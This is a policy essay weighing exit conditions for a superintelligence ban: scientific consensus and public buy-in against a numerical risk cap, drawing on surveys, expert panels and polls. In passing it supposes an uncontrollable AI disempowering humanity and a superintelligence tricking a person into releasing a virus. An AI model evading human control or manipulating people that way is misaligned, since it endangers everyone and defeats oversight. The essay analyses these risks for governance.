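# When a ban on superintelligence could be lifted: scientific consensus and public support, or a numerical limit on risk

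## Two kinds of condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would do nearly every kind of mental work significantly better than any human. Several leading AI companies say they plan to build it in the coming decade. Some researchers, including some at those companies, fear that nobody could control it and that it might kill everyone. A growing number of scientists, public figures and legislators want governments to ban its development.

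Anyone who proposes a ban on superintelligence has to decide whether it should ever end, and on what terms. A ban's exit condition is what must be true before it ends. Under some proposals, scientists must agree that superintelligence is safe, and the public must want it. Another approach is to allow building only if the probability of catastrophe is no higher than a set limit.

The choice has become practical in late 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has his own bill before the UK Parliament. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government calls a ban the wrong approach. In the US, Sanders plans to try again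 in January 2027, when he will have a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known condition stated in words comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. In October 2025 it issued the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want superintelligence banned until scientists have reached "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the plan to build it also has "strong public buy-in" (quoted from the institute's press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's web pages give conflicting launch dates, but the forum user plex (2025) linked to the text on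 22 October in *Statement on Superintelligence*.

The first half is the consensus test and the second is the public buy-in test. The ban would continue if either test were not met.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a short preamble that describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release defines it less strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" such tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and persuasion but could not run a small office for a month might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

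Draft laws define superintelligence in other ways. Sanders and Casar include any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, whatever else it can do, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Sobel's bill covers AI that can seriously damage British security by making human authorities ineffective, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. In September 2026 President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so a federal paper in favour of "super intelligence" may be about ordinary software.

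People often confuse the Statement with an earlier letter from the same institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It drew 31,810 signatures, against 134,015 for the Statement by August 2026. The 2023 signatories wanted to halt work already under way, whereas the Statement concerns a system that does not exist yet. thezvi, who signed the Statement, expects that any reasonable version of the ban would leave most current AI development alone for some years.

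The two texts also differ in how the halt ends, since the letter gives a length of time and the Statement gives conditions. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the request as a six-month pause, but the letter itself asks for at least six months and gives no rule for what follows. The letter contains much of what an exit condition needs. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the pause writing safety protocols, outside experts were to audit them, and systems that followed them were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But nothing in the text makes the end of the pause depend on those protocols. The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. The Statement makes the end of the ban depend on two conditions, but it includes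 neither outside audits nor a standard of proof.

### A condition with a number in it

The numerical kind of condition is a probability cap, a stated limit on the probability of catastrophe above which nobody may build superintelligence. For example, a law could allow building it only if the chance of human extinction is below one in a million (an illustrative figure).

Some supporters of the Statement already think in roughly these terms. As thezvi reads it, superintelligence should wait until the risk of everyone dying, or of humanity losing control over its future, is very low, though not necessarily zero. A cap replaces "very low" with a number, and the example's one in a million would be demanding. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts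 the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is more than 100,000 times the cap, though the comparison is loose because his estimate covers AI in general over ten years and the cap might cover a single project.

A probability cap applies to residual risk, the probability of catastrophe that remains after all safety measures are in place. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of dangerous ability in an AI system that triggers safeguards or a halt, with no probability attached. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of capability thresholds for superintelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well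 a language model predicts text. The numbers in such a scheme describe how able the system is, and "adequate" still needs a definition.

### What an exit condition has to settle

A condition for lifting a ban, whether stated in words or numbers, can be applied only if it specifies what claim must be shown, what evidence counts, who judges, how sure the judge must be, and what happens if nobody decides.

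Even the numerical rule's claim, which looks like its strongest part, has two gaps. "Catastrophe" in debates over superintelligence usually means either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Statement covers both, because its signatories want development to be controllable as well as safe. The example cap covers only extinction, so a future in which people survived under the permanent rule of machines would satisfy it. The cap also doesn't specify whether one in a million is the limit for each system, each year, or the whole enterprise. If it applies to each system and companies build a thousand of them, the total risk allowed comes to about one in a thousand, assuming the risks are independent.

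The Statement relies on what scientists think and what the public wants as its evidence. Scientists would need evidence of their own before they agreed, and the Statement leaves them to decide what it should be. A cap could be supported by evidence such as expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities and combining their answers, or a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The example rule requires neither, although aircraft regulators would not accept a number from a manufacturer without supporting evidence, and it is hard to see why an AI regulator should.

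Someone then has to make the judgement, and at present the companies mostly do so. A House of Commons committee heard in 2026 that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result. This division is useful because a single judge can easily confuse the political choice of how much risk to tolerate with the technical task of estimating it.

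A cap on risk does not specify how sure the judge must be that the cap is met. People miss this part of the condition most often, because a cap seems to include it. Suppose the cap is one in a million, and a judge is 95% confident in an analysis that puts the risk at that level. She allows a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is one in a hundred. Her overall probability of extinction is then about one in two thousand, five hundred times the cap. A rule without a required level of confidence doesn't settle whether the developer has passed. The 2023 letter mixes confidence with the size of the risk. Its standard is safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", but in a footnote the institute offers as precedent an international principle against "unreasonable safety risk". A reactor with a well-measured one-in-ten chance of meltdown poses an unreasonable risk even though nobody doubts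 the size of that risk.

The last part is the default. Under both the Statement and the example cap, the ban stays in force until somebody finds that the condition holds. This favours opponents of building superintelligence, who can keep the ban in place by delaying that finding, whereas a pause with a fixed end date favours developers, who only have to wait.

| What the condition must settle | Statement on Superintelligence | "Build only if the chance of extinction is below one in a million" |
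|---|---|---|
| The claim to be shown | Partly filled: safe and controllable development, strong public support; no level of safety | Partly filled: a precise limit on extinction; no unit, and nothing on loss of control |
| The evidence that counts | Partly filled: the views of scientists and the public; no way of measuring either | Empty |
| Who judges | Empty | Empty |
| How sure the judge must be | Empty: "broad" concerns how many scientists agree, and says nothing of their confidence | Empty: the number is the size of the risk |
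| What happens if nobody decides | Filled: the ban stays | Filled: the ban stays |

A legislator could supply any details that either kind of condition leaves out. For example, a law could name a national academy to judge whether there is a scientific consensus, or specify how confident regulators must be that the risk is below the limit. A fair comparison would therefore use the best completed version of each kind, and would not reject a one-sentence appeal in favor of a detailed regulation merely because the appeal is short.

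### Three yardsticks

A completed condition should first be clear, so that two honest judges given the same evidence would reach the same verdict. A numerical cap makes it easy to compare an estimated risk with the limit, since nobody disputes that three in a million is more than one in a million. But judges can still disagree about the estimate. A judge who shares Hubinger's fears and one who trusts a developer's safety case can read the cap the same way and still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred thousand.

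People who are not judging honestly may also try to game a condition, which means meeting its letter without achieving what it exists to secure. A company might fund the scientists whose agreement counts, or go from one consultant to the next until it found a low enough risk estimate. A condition's resistance to gaming is how hard it is to game for someone with a great deal of money at stake.

The remaining criterion is political feasibility, meaning whether a legislature, or several governments together, could adopt the condition and then keep to it when a powerful company or a rival country pushes back. A vague condition has some advantages here. The Statement's early signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned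 about superintelligence, signed although he would have written it differently. It is hard to imagine all of these people agreeing on a numerical limit, who should judge whether it has been met, and how confident that judge must be.

The exit condition can also reduce support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, presents it as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The policy analyst Dean Ball took nearly the opposite view in an exchange that thezvi records. Ball said that he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but that waiting for proof of safety worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue in practice. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.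 thezvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. But the worry deserves an answer, because a ban that stopped the research needed to satisfy its own exit condition would in effect be permanent.

Ball also objected that any workable version of the Statement would be unpleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. In response, thezvi accepted this but doubted that it was relevant. That doubt is probably right about the demand for a ban, but Ball has the stronger argument about the condition for lifting one. A factory inspector can check a child's age on a birth certificate, and no comparable document exists for a scientific consensus or a one-in-a-million risk.

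## What would count as broad scientific consensus on safety

Researchers record what experts in their field believe in surveys, forecasting panels and official assessments, and a law that used the consensus test would probably rely on one of these. Its drafters would first have to decide what scientists must agree on and which scientists to ask.

### The claim to be agreed

The Statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Scientists could more easily agree that it *can* be done safely, because that requires only a method that works. "Will" also covers how developers behave. A scientist who has checked a method may not know whether a company would follow it when a competitor is close behind, or whether thieves could copy the system and run it without its safeguards.

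It is also unclear whose superintelligence scientists must agree is safe. Lifting the ban would let every developer build one, so taken literally, the condition would require scientists to expect even the least careful developer to do so safely. A law could instead require consensus on one named project, whose design scientists could inspect, and exempt only that project. This condition would be much easier to meet, but it would turn the ban into a licensing system.

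The consensus condition also doesn't specify how safe superintelligence must be. If one scientist calls a one-in-a-hundred risk safe and another accepts no more than one in a million, their votes for "safe" mean different things. A carefully drafted consensus test would therefore need something close to a probability cap.

### Which scientists

Researchers who publish on machine learning, the technique behind current AI systems, are the easiest group to list, but many of them have never worked on safety. Safety researchers have thought about the risks for longer, but some chose the field because they were already worried about the danger. Staff at the leading laboratories know the newest systems best, but they work for companies that would benefit if superintelligence were judged safe.

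Other disciplines matter too, because many accounts of catastrophe depend on events outside computing. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines a superintelligence tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would probably fail. He compares it to building with Lego without the instructions, since one step out of order ruins the result. On that point his opinion should count for more than that of a colleague who has studied only software. His opinion doesn't settle the question, though, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than Xing at working out the order of the steps.

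Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to predictions of extinction on more general grounds. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong. Her standard would be just as hard to meet for anyone claiming that superintelligence will be safe, because the decisive test comes only after someone has built it.

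### Surveys of published researchers

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The first three rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces the results of the fourth. AI Impacts collected the fourth-round answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

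*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% put the probability at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

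No reasonable definition of "broad" could turn these answers into a consensus on safety. If it meant three-quarters of respondents, the most reassuring claim to come close would be that the risk is below 25%, which 74% accept. Requiring a larger share would make the claim less reassuring. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of 1,321 answers to the same question in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%. So 95% of those researchers could have agreed only that the risk was no higher than 70%.

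The result can also depend on how the answers are combined. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. If a law had required the experts' estimate to be below 10%, the median would have met the requirement but the mean would not. A year later the median had risen to 10%, while the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion may have been enough to double the median.

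A more serious problem for a legislator is that AI Impacts asks about a different claim from the one in the Statement. Its question covers the future of AI as a whole, including the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build it, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Another is certain that someone will build it and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Ignoring other dangers from AI, both should answer 5%, even though the first researcher's estimate of the risk from building superintelligence, which is the risk the ban concerns, is ten times the second's.

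Some sceptics would give low estimates of the risk for reasons unrelated to safeguards. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion, written against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that self-improving software will reach a plateau. A scientist who agreed could put the risk near zero without believing that anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. The consensus test would therefore have to measure what scientists expect to happen if a project succeeds in building one.

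According to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns that the sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which it drew its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the risk figure, since people who expect rapid progress may also expect more danger from it.

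### Panels that answer more than once

A one-time survey soon goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, repeatedly questions a standing group of specialists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific numerical predictions and later checks their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. In late spring 2026, it asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg calls the institute's polling the best attempt it knows of. Bloomberg itself concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

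LEAP's published medians mostly concern AI progress and its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Experts predict that generative AI will assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median prediction is 10%. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, according to Portfolio.

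The main advantage of using a standing panel to test for consensus is that its members have a record of predictions. A legislature could give more weight to panel members whose earlier predictions came true, which it can't do with anonymous survey respondents. But those predictions concern things like working hours, and members who got them right may not be better at predicting whether a superintelligence can be controlled.

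Domain experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, can also disagree widely. Kauk notes that in a tournament the institute reported in 2023, the two groups' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten. If a limit were set between those estimates, one group would put the risk below it and the other would put the risk above it.

Organisers can try to narrow such gaps with a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts from late 2025. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counts a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic.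 Humanity could recover from either, so an expert could agree with all these judgements and still think extinction very unlikely, even though the results sound far more alarming than the AI Impacts figures.

### Written assessments

Polls count every respondent equally, including those who have barely thought about the question. An assessment panel can assign biology questions to biologists, compare the evidence, and explain its conclusions in writing. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its authors review published research and attach standard terms to their findings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. A law could specify which finding from such a body would lift a ban.

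The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose secretariat combines staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The report synthesizes existing research, but it differs from an IPCC report in that, according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. A statement in the report that superintelligence is safe would therefore not prove that its contributors agreed. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the contents. He also signed the Statement, and opponents of the ban would object to leaving the verdict with him, however fair he was.

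An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. Researchers could not yet explain in terms people understand how such systems arrive at their outputs. The contributors also acknowledged that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. The report is two years old, but its format would suit a consensus test better than a poll would, because readers can see what evidence was missing and check later whether anyone has supplied it.

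The international report would need new rules if it were used to judge whether there is a consensus on safety. The experts who write it could vote on each finding about safety and publish their dissents. Copying the IPCC's line-by-line approval would be riskier, since a single government could hold up a finding it disliked, and under the Statement the ban would then continue.

### How the verdict changes with the group

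Surveys of published authors tend to miss people who are often more worried than those they reach. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. These figures fit Evan Hubinger's, but they are weak evidence about laboratory staff in general, because Palisade found its subjects through personal contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented.

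Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). One departing employee can't establish what his colleagues as a whole believe. A proper survey of employees at AI companies would be more useful to a legislator than another dozen interviews.

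A newer poll shows how much researchers' apparent views on safety depend on the question asked. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, so campaigners on either side could quote the poll accurately. Nearly 6% also thought that superintelligence already exists, and it is unclear how they would interpret a question about whether to permit it.

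| Who answered | Number | Harm in question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | 1,489 | The same, in three wordings | Mean 18.2%; 51% gave at least 10% | Portfolio |
| International experts, late 2025 | 272 | A million deaths or $100 billion lost within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
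| Current and former laboratory staff, 2026 | 12 published interviews | Extinction | Individual estimates include "at least 10%" and about 50% | SMARTmania |
| Authors of AI research, October 2026 | 103 | Major risk from self-improving AI within five years | 30.4% very plausible | Playtech |

A legislature should decide what to ask and which groups to ask before anyone collects the answers. It should probably also count each group separately, because in a pooled vote a thousand authors would far outnumber a few dozen specialists in controlling AI. With separate counts, however, the most worried group can keep the ban in place by itself.

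Researchers come much closer to agreeing that AI safety needs more work. In 2016, 47% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety work to have higher priority, and a later survey found 68%, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the latest AI Impacts round, Portfolio reports, 72% wanted more safety research. The samples differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. This agreement does not extend to slowing AI down. In the same round, 34% said faster global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose slower progress.

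### Is the phrase too vague, or impossible to satisfy?

These choices partly support Dean Ball's complaint that the Statement is far easier to sign than to put into practice. In the exchange that thezvi records, the blogger Scott Alexander answered Ball by defending vague statements of intent, arguing that they let people discover how many others share their concern and that specific plans can come afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo likewise said that the text was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

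Alexander's defence works for a petition, since parliaments often begin with a public demand and write the procedure later, and they could do so here. For example, a law could lift the ban for a named project once 80% of the respondents in each of three groups had read the same published evidence and put the project's chance of causing catastrophe below a stated level. People may dislike the details of this rule, but it is specific. However, a different choice of group or question could reverse the verdict, so the people who draft the procedure would have much of the power that the Statement appears to give to scientists. People who signed the Statement may also disagree about what the law should say.

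A reader who commented on thezvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met such criteria, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones. Nobody polled scientists before most of these were introduced, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed. The comment is more persuasive as a warning against requiring unanimity. Some researchers may believe that people can never control something much cleverer than themselves, and no test result would change their minds. Even a few such researchers would make unanimity impossible, though 80% agreement could still be reached.

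The evidence may be the harder obstacle to consensus. Developers can test control methods on weaker systems, but scientists would still have to judge whether the results carry over to a superintelligence, and they could disagree about this in good faith for decades. Supporters of the ban would reply that it should then stay in place, and that follows from their view of the danger. But they should then admit that the condition for lifting the ban may never be met, and not present the ban as a short delay while researchers finish their work.

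### When experts agree and are wrong

Agreement among scientists is valuable mainly if they reached it independently. Suppose a control method has a hidden flaw and each of ten reviewers has an even chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they all rely on the same faulty test, the chance is one in two. A unanimous vote alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

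Kauk provides an extreme example of agreement without independence. He put AI Impacts' question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from 33 developers. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of human researchers. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which may include published expert polls, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar sources. Scientists also read the same papers and use the same tests, so their agreement may not be fully independent either.

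Experts' expectations about AI have already moved a long way. In 2022 the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave an even chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later the date was 2047, and in the fourth round it was 2042, according to Portfolio. The shift doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new. But a government that relied on the 2022 figure would have found a year later that experts thought it had twelve years less to prepare.

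The wording of a question can affect the answers more than the passage of time does. When AI Impacts asked in the fourth round about the automation of all occupations, the median date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks. The two questions differ somewhat, but Portfolio reports that the researchers can't fully explain the gap. If opinion on safety is equally sensitive, a consensus obtained with one wording might disappear with another. Asking the question in several ways would be an easy precaution.

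Expert agreement still has value, because legislators have no better source of knowledge about AI than the people who study it, and a single regulator would be at least as likely to overlook a flaw. But a vote of scientists should not be enough to lift a ban. A stronger test would also require several teams to try to defeat the safeguards, each with its own methods, and scientists to vote only after reading the results. If any team succeeded, the ban should stay until someone fixed the flaw, even if 95% of scientists were content to proceed.

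## What would count as strong public buy-in

A project that passed the consensus test could still fail the public buy-in test, because the public may refuse something that experts consider safe.

### Safe but unwanted

People might have good reasons to refuse. The Statement's preamble, which thezvi reproduces, lists economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and dignity alongside extinction. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still do most paid work better than any employee. It would also give those owners enormous power over everyone else, and better control over the system would make that power more secure.

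Americans give these reasons about as much weight as extinction. In Bryson Gillette's survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute released alongside the Statement, 66% of adults called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop "superhuman AI". For concentration of power the figure was 65%, and for AI replacing human decision-making it was also 65%.

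Worry about jobs has grown as well. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Proof that an AI tool works well is apparently not enough to make people want it, since most people in the same poll would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the tool had been proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI.

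### The argument from consent

The usual argument for requiring strong public buy-in is that people who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would almost certainly help. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains in Hardin's press release that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

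However, a patient can avoid the dangers of an operation by refusing it, whereas nobody could opt out of a risk of human extinction. If every person had a veto, one refusal would be enough to keep the ban in place. Any workable test must therefore replace individual consent with a collective decision that can override some people. If 70% of voters accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction in return for cures and wealth, the other 30% face the same danger without agreeing to it. Requiring a larger majority would reduce the number of people overruled, but anyone still overruled could not refuse the risk as a patient can refuse surgery.

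A ban also burdens people who never agreed to it. Someone with a fatal disease might gladly accept some risk for the chance of a cure, and 58% of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI. The best argument for favouring those who refuse to lift the ban is that the public can still lift it later, but may not get a second chance if lifting it proves to be a mistake. This supports requiring more than a bare majority, though the argument is less persuasive to dying patients, who can't wait for a later decision.

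The Statement doesn't specify which public must agree. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but a catastrophe caused by an American project could kill everyone. If people should have a say because they bear the risk, everyone in the world should have one. People not yet born also have a great deal at stake, but nobody can ask them. A law could create a trustee to speak for them, but the trustee would have to guess what they would want.

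"Buy-in" is also ambiguous. Daniel Kokotajlo remembers hearing colleagues at OpenAI say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", according to thezvi. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work. A successful sales campaign might produce high poll numbers without winning consent, which requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse.

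### What Americans have told pollsters

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. The firm classed 64% as "not bought in", meaning they wanted such AI never developed, or developed only after someone had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute treats this 5% as supporters of the status quo.

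thezvi reports the 64% as agreement with the Statement, but that is too generous. It includes 30% who said "never", and they reject the idea that the ban should have an exit condition at all. Only about 34% wanted to wait for proof of safety and control. The institute also finished the survey more than two weeks before the Statement appeared, so respondents were not judging its text.

The same figures show roughly how hard the buy-in test would be to pass. Another 16% were already "bought in", and the firm classed a further 16% as ambiguous. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had been waiting for proof then supported it, support would reach about 50%. Adding all the ambiguous respondents would bring it to about 66%. A law that defined "strong" as two-thirds might therefore keep the ban in place even after scientists confirmed safety, unless some of those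 who said "never" changed their minds.

Verasight, a polling firm with no evident stake in the Statement, had found similar caution that summer. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Congress could meet that condition by passing a law, even if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence.

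Polls from 2026 vary more. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette survey in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The question and sample differed from those used in 2025, so this doesn't show that opposition has fallen. The highest figure for a ban comes from a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders and Casar proposal. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams) reports that 68% supported pausing advanced AI temporarily and prohibiting superintelligence permanently. That is more than twice the share who said "never" a year earlier, but some people may have supported the proposal mainly for the pause.

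Support falls when pollsters offer milder choices or ask about AI in general. A Public First survey for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found that less than half of respondents favoured a pause. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of development, and more chose slowing down than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

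| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger? | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only once safe and controllable; 16% bought in |
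| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 US likely voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | What should US companies do about the pace of AI? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
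| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 US registered voters, late September 2026 | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |

### How wording changes the answer

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, asked the same 1,007 likely voters several versions of a question about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

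These answers conflict less than they seem to. The standards offered to voters included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so voters may have expected them to serve the same purpose as a ban. The 82% is probably also somewhat inflated, because people tend to agree with a statement when a pollster asks only whether they agree or disagree.

How a survey defines the technology also matters. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an older survey question about superintelligence as one about AGI. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, machines need only beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Someone could welcome such a machine and still oppose one that outperforms everyone.

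These polls also measure opinion on what should happen now, while a buy-in test would measure opinion on what should happen after scientists had declared a particular project safe. The strictest option in the questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) is an "indefinite pause", and a person who chooses it may or may not want the pause to end one day. As with surveys of scientists, a legislature should settle the wording of the poll question in advance, ideally years before any project is ready. Public First has given the British government similar advice about warning signs of dangerous AI, arguing that once a technology exists, it is too easy to find reasons why it isn't dangerous.

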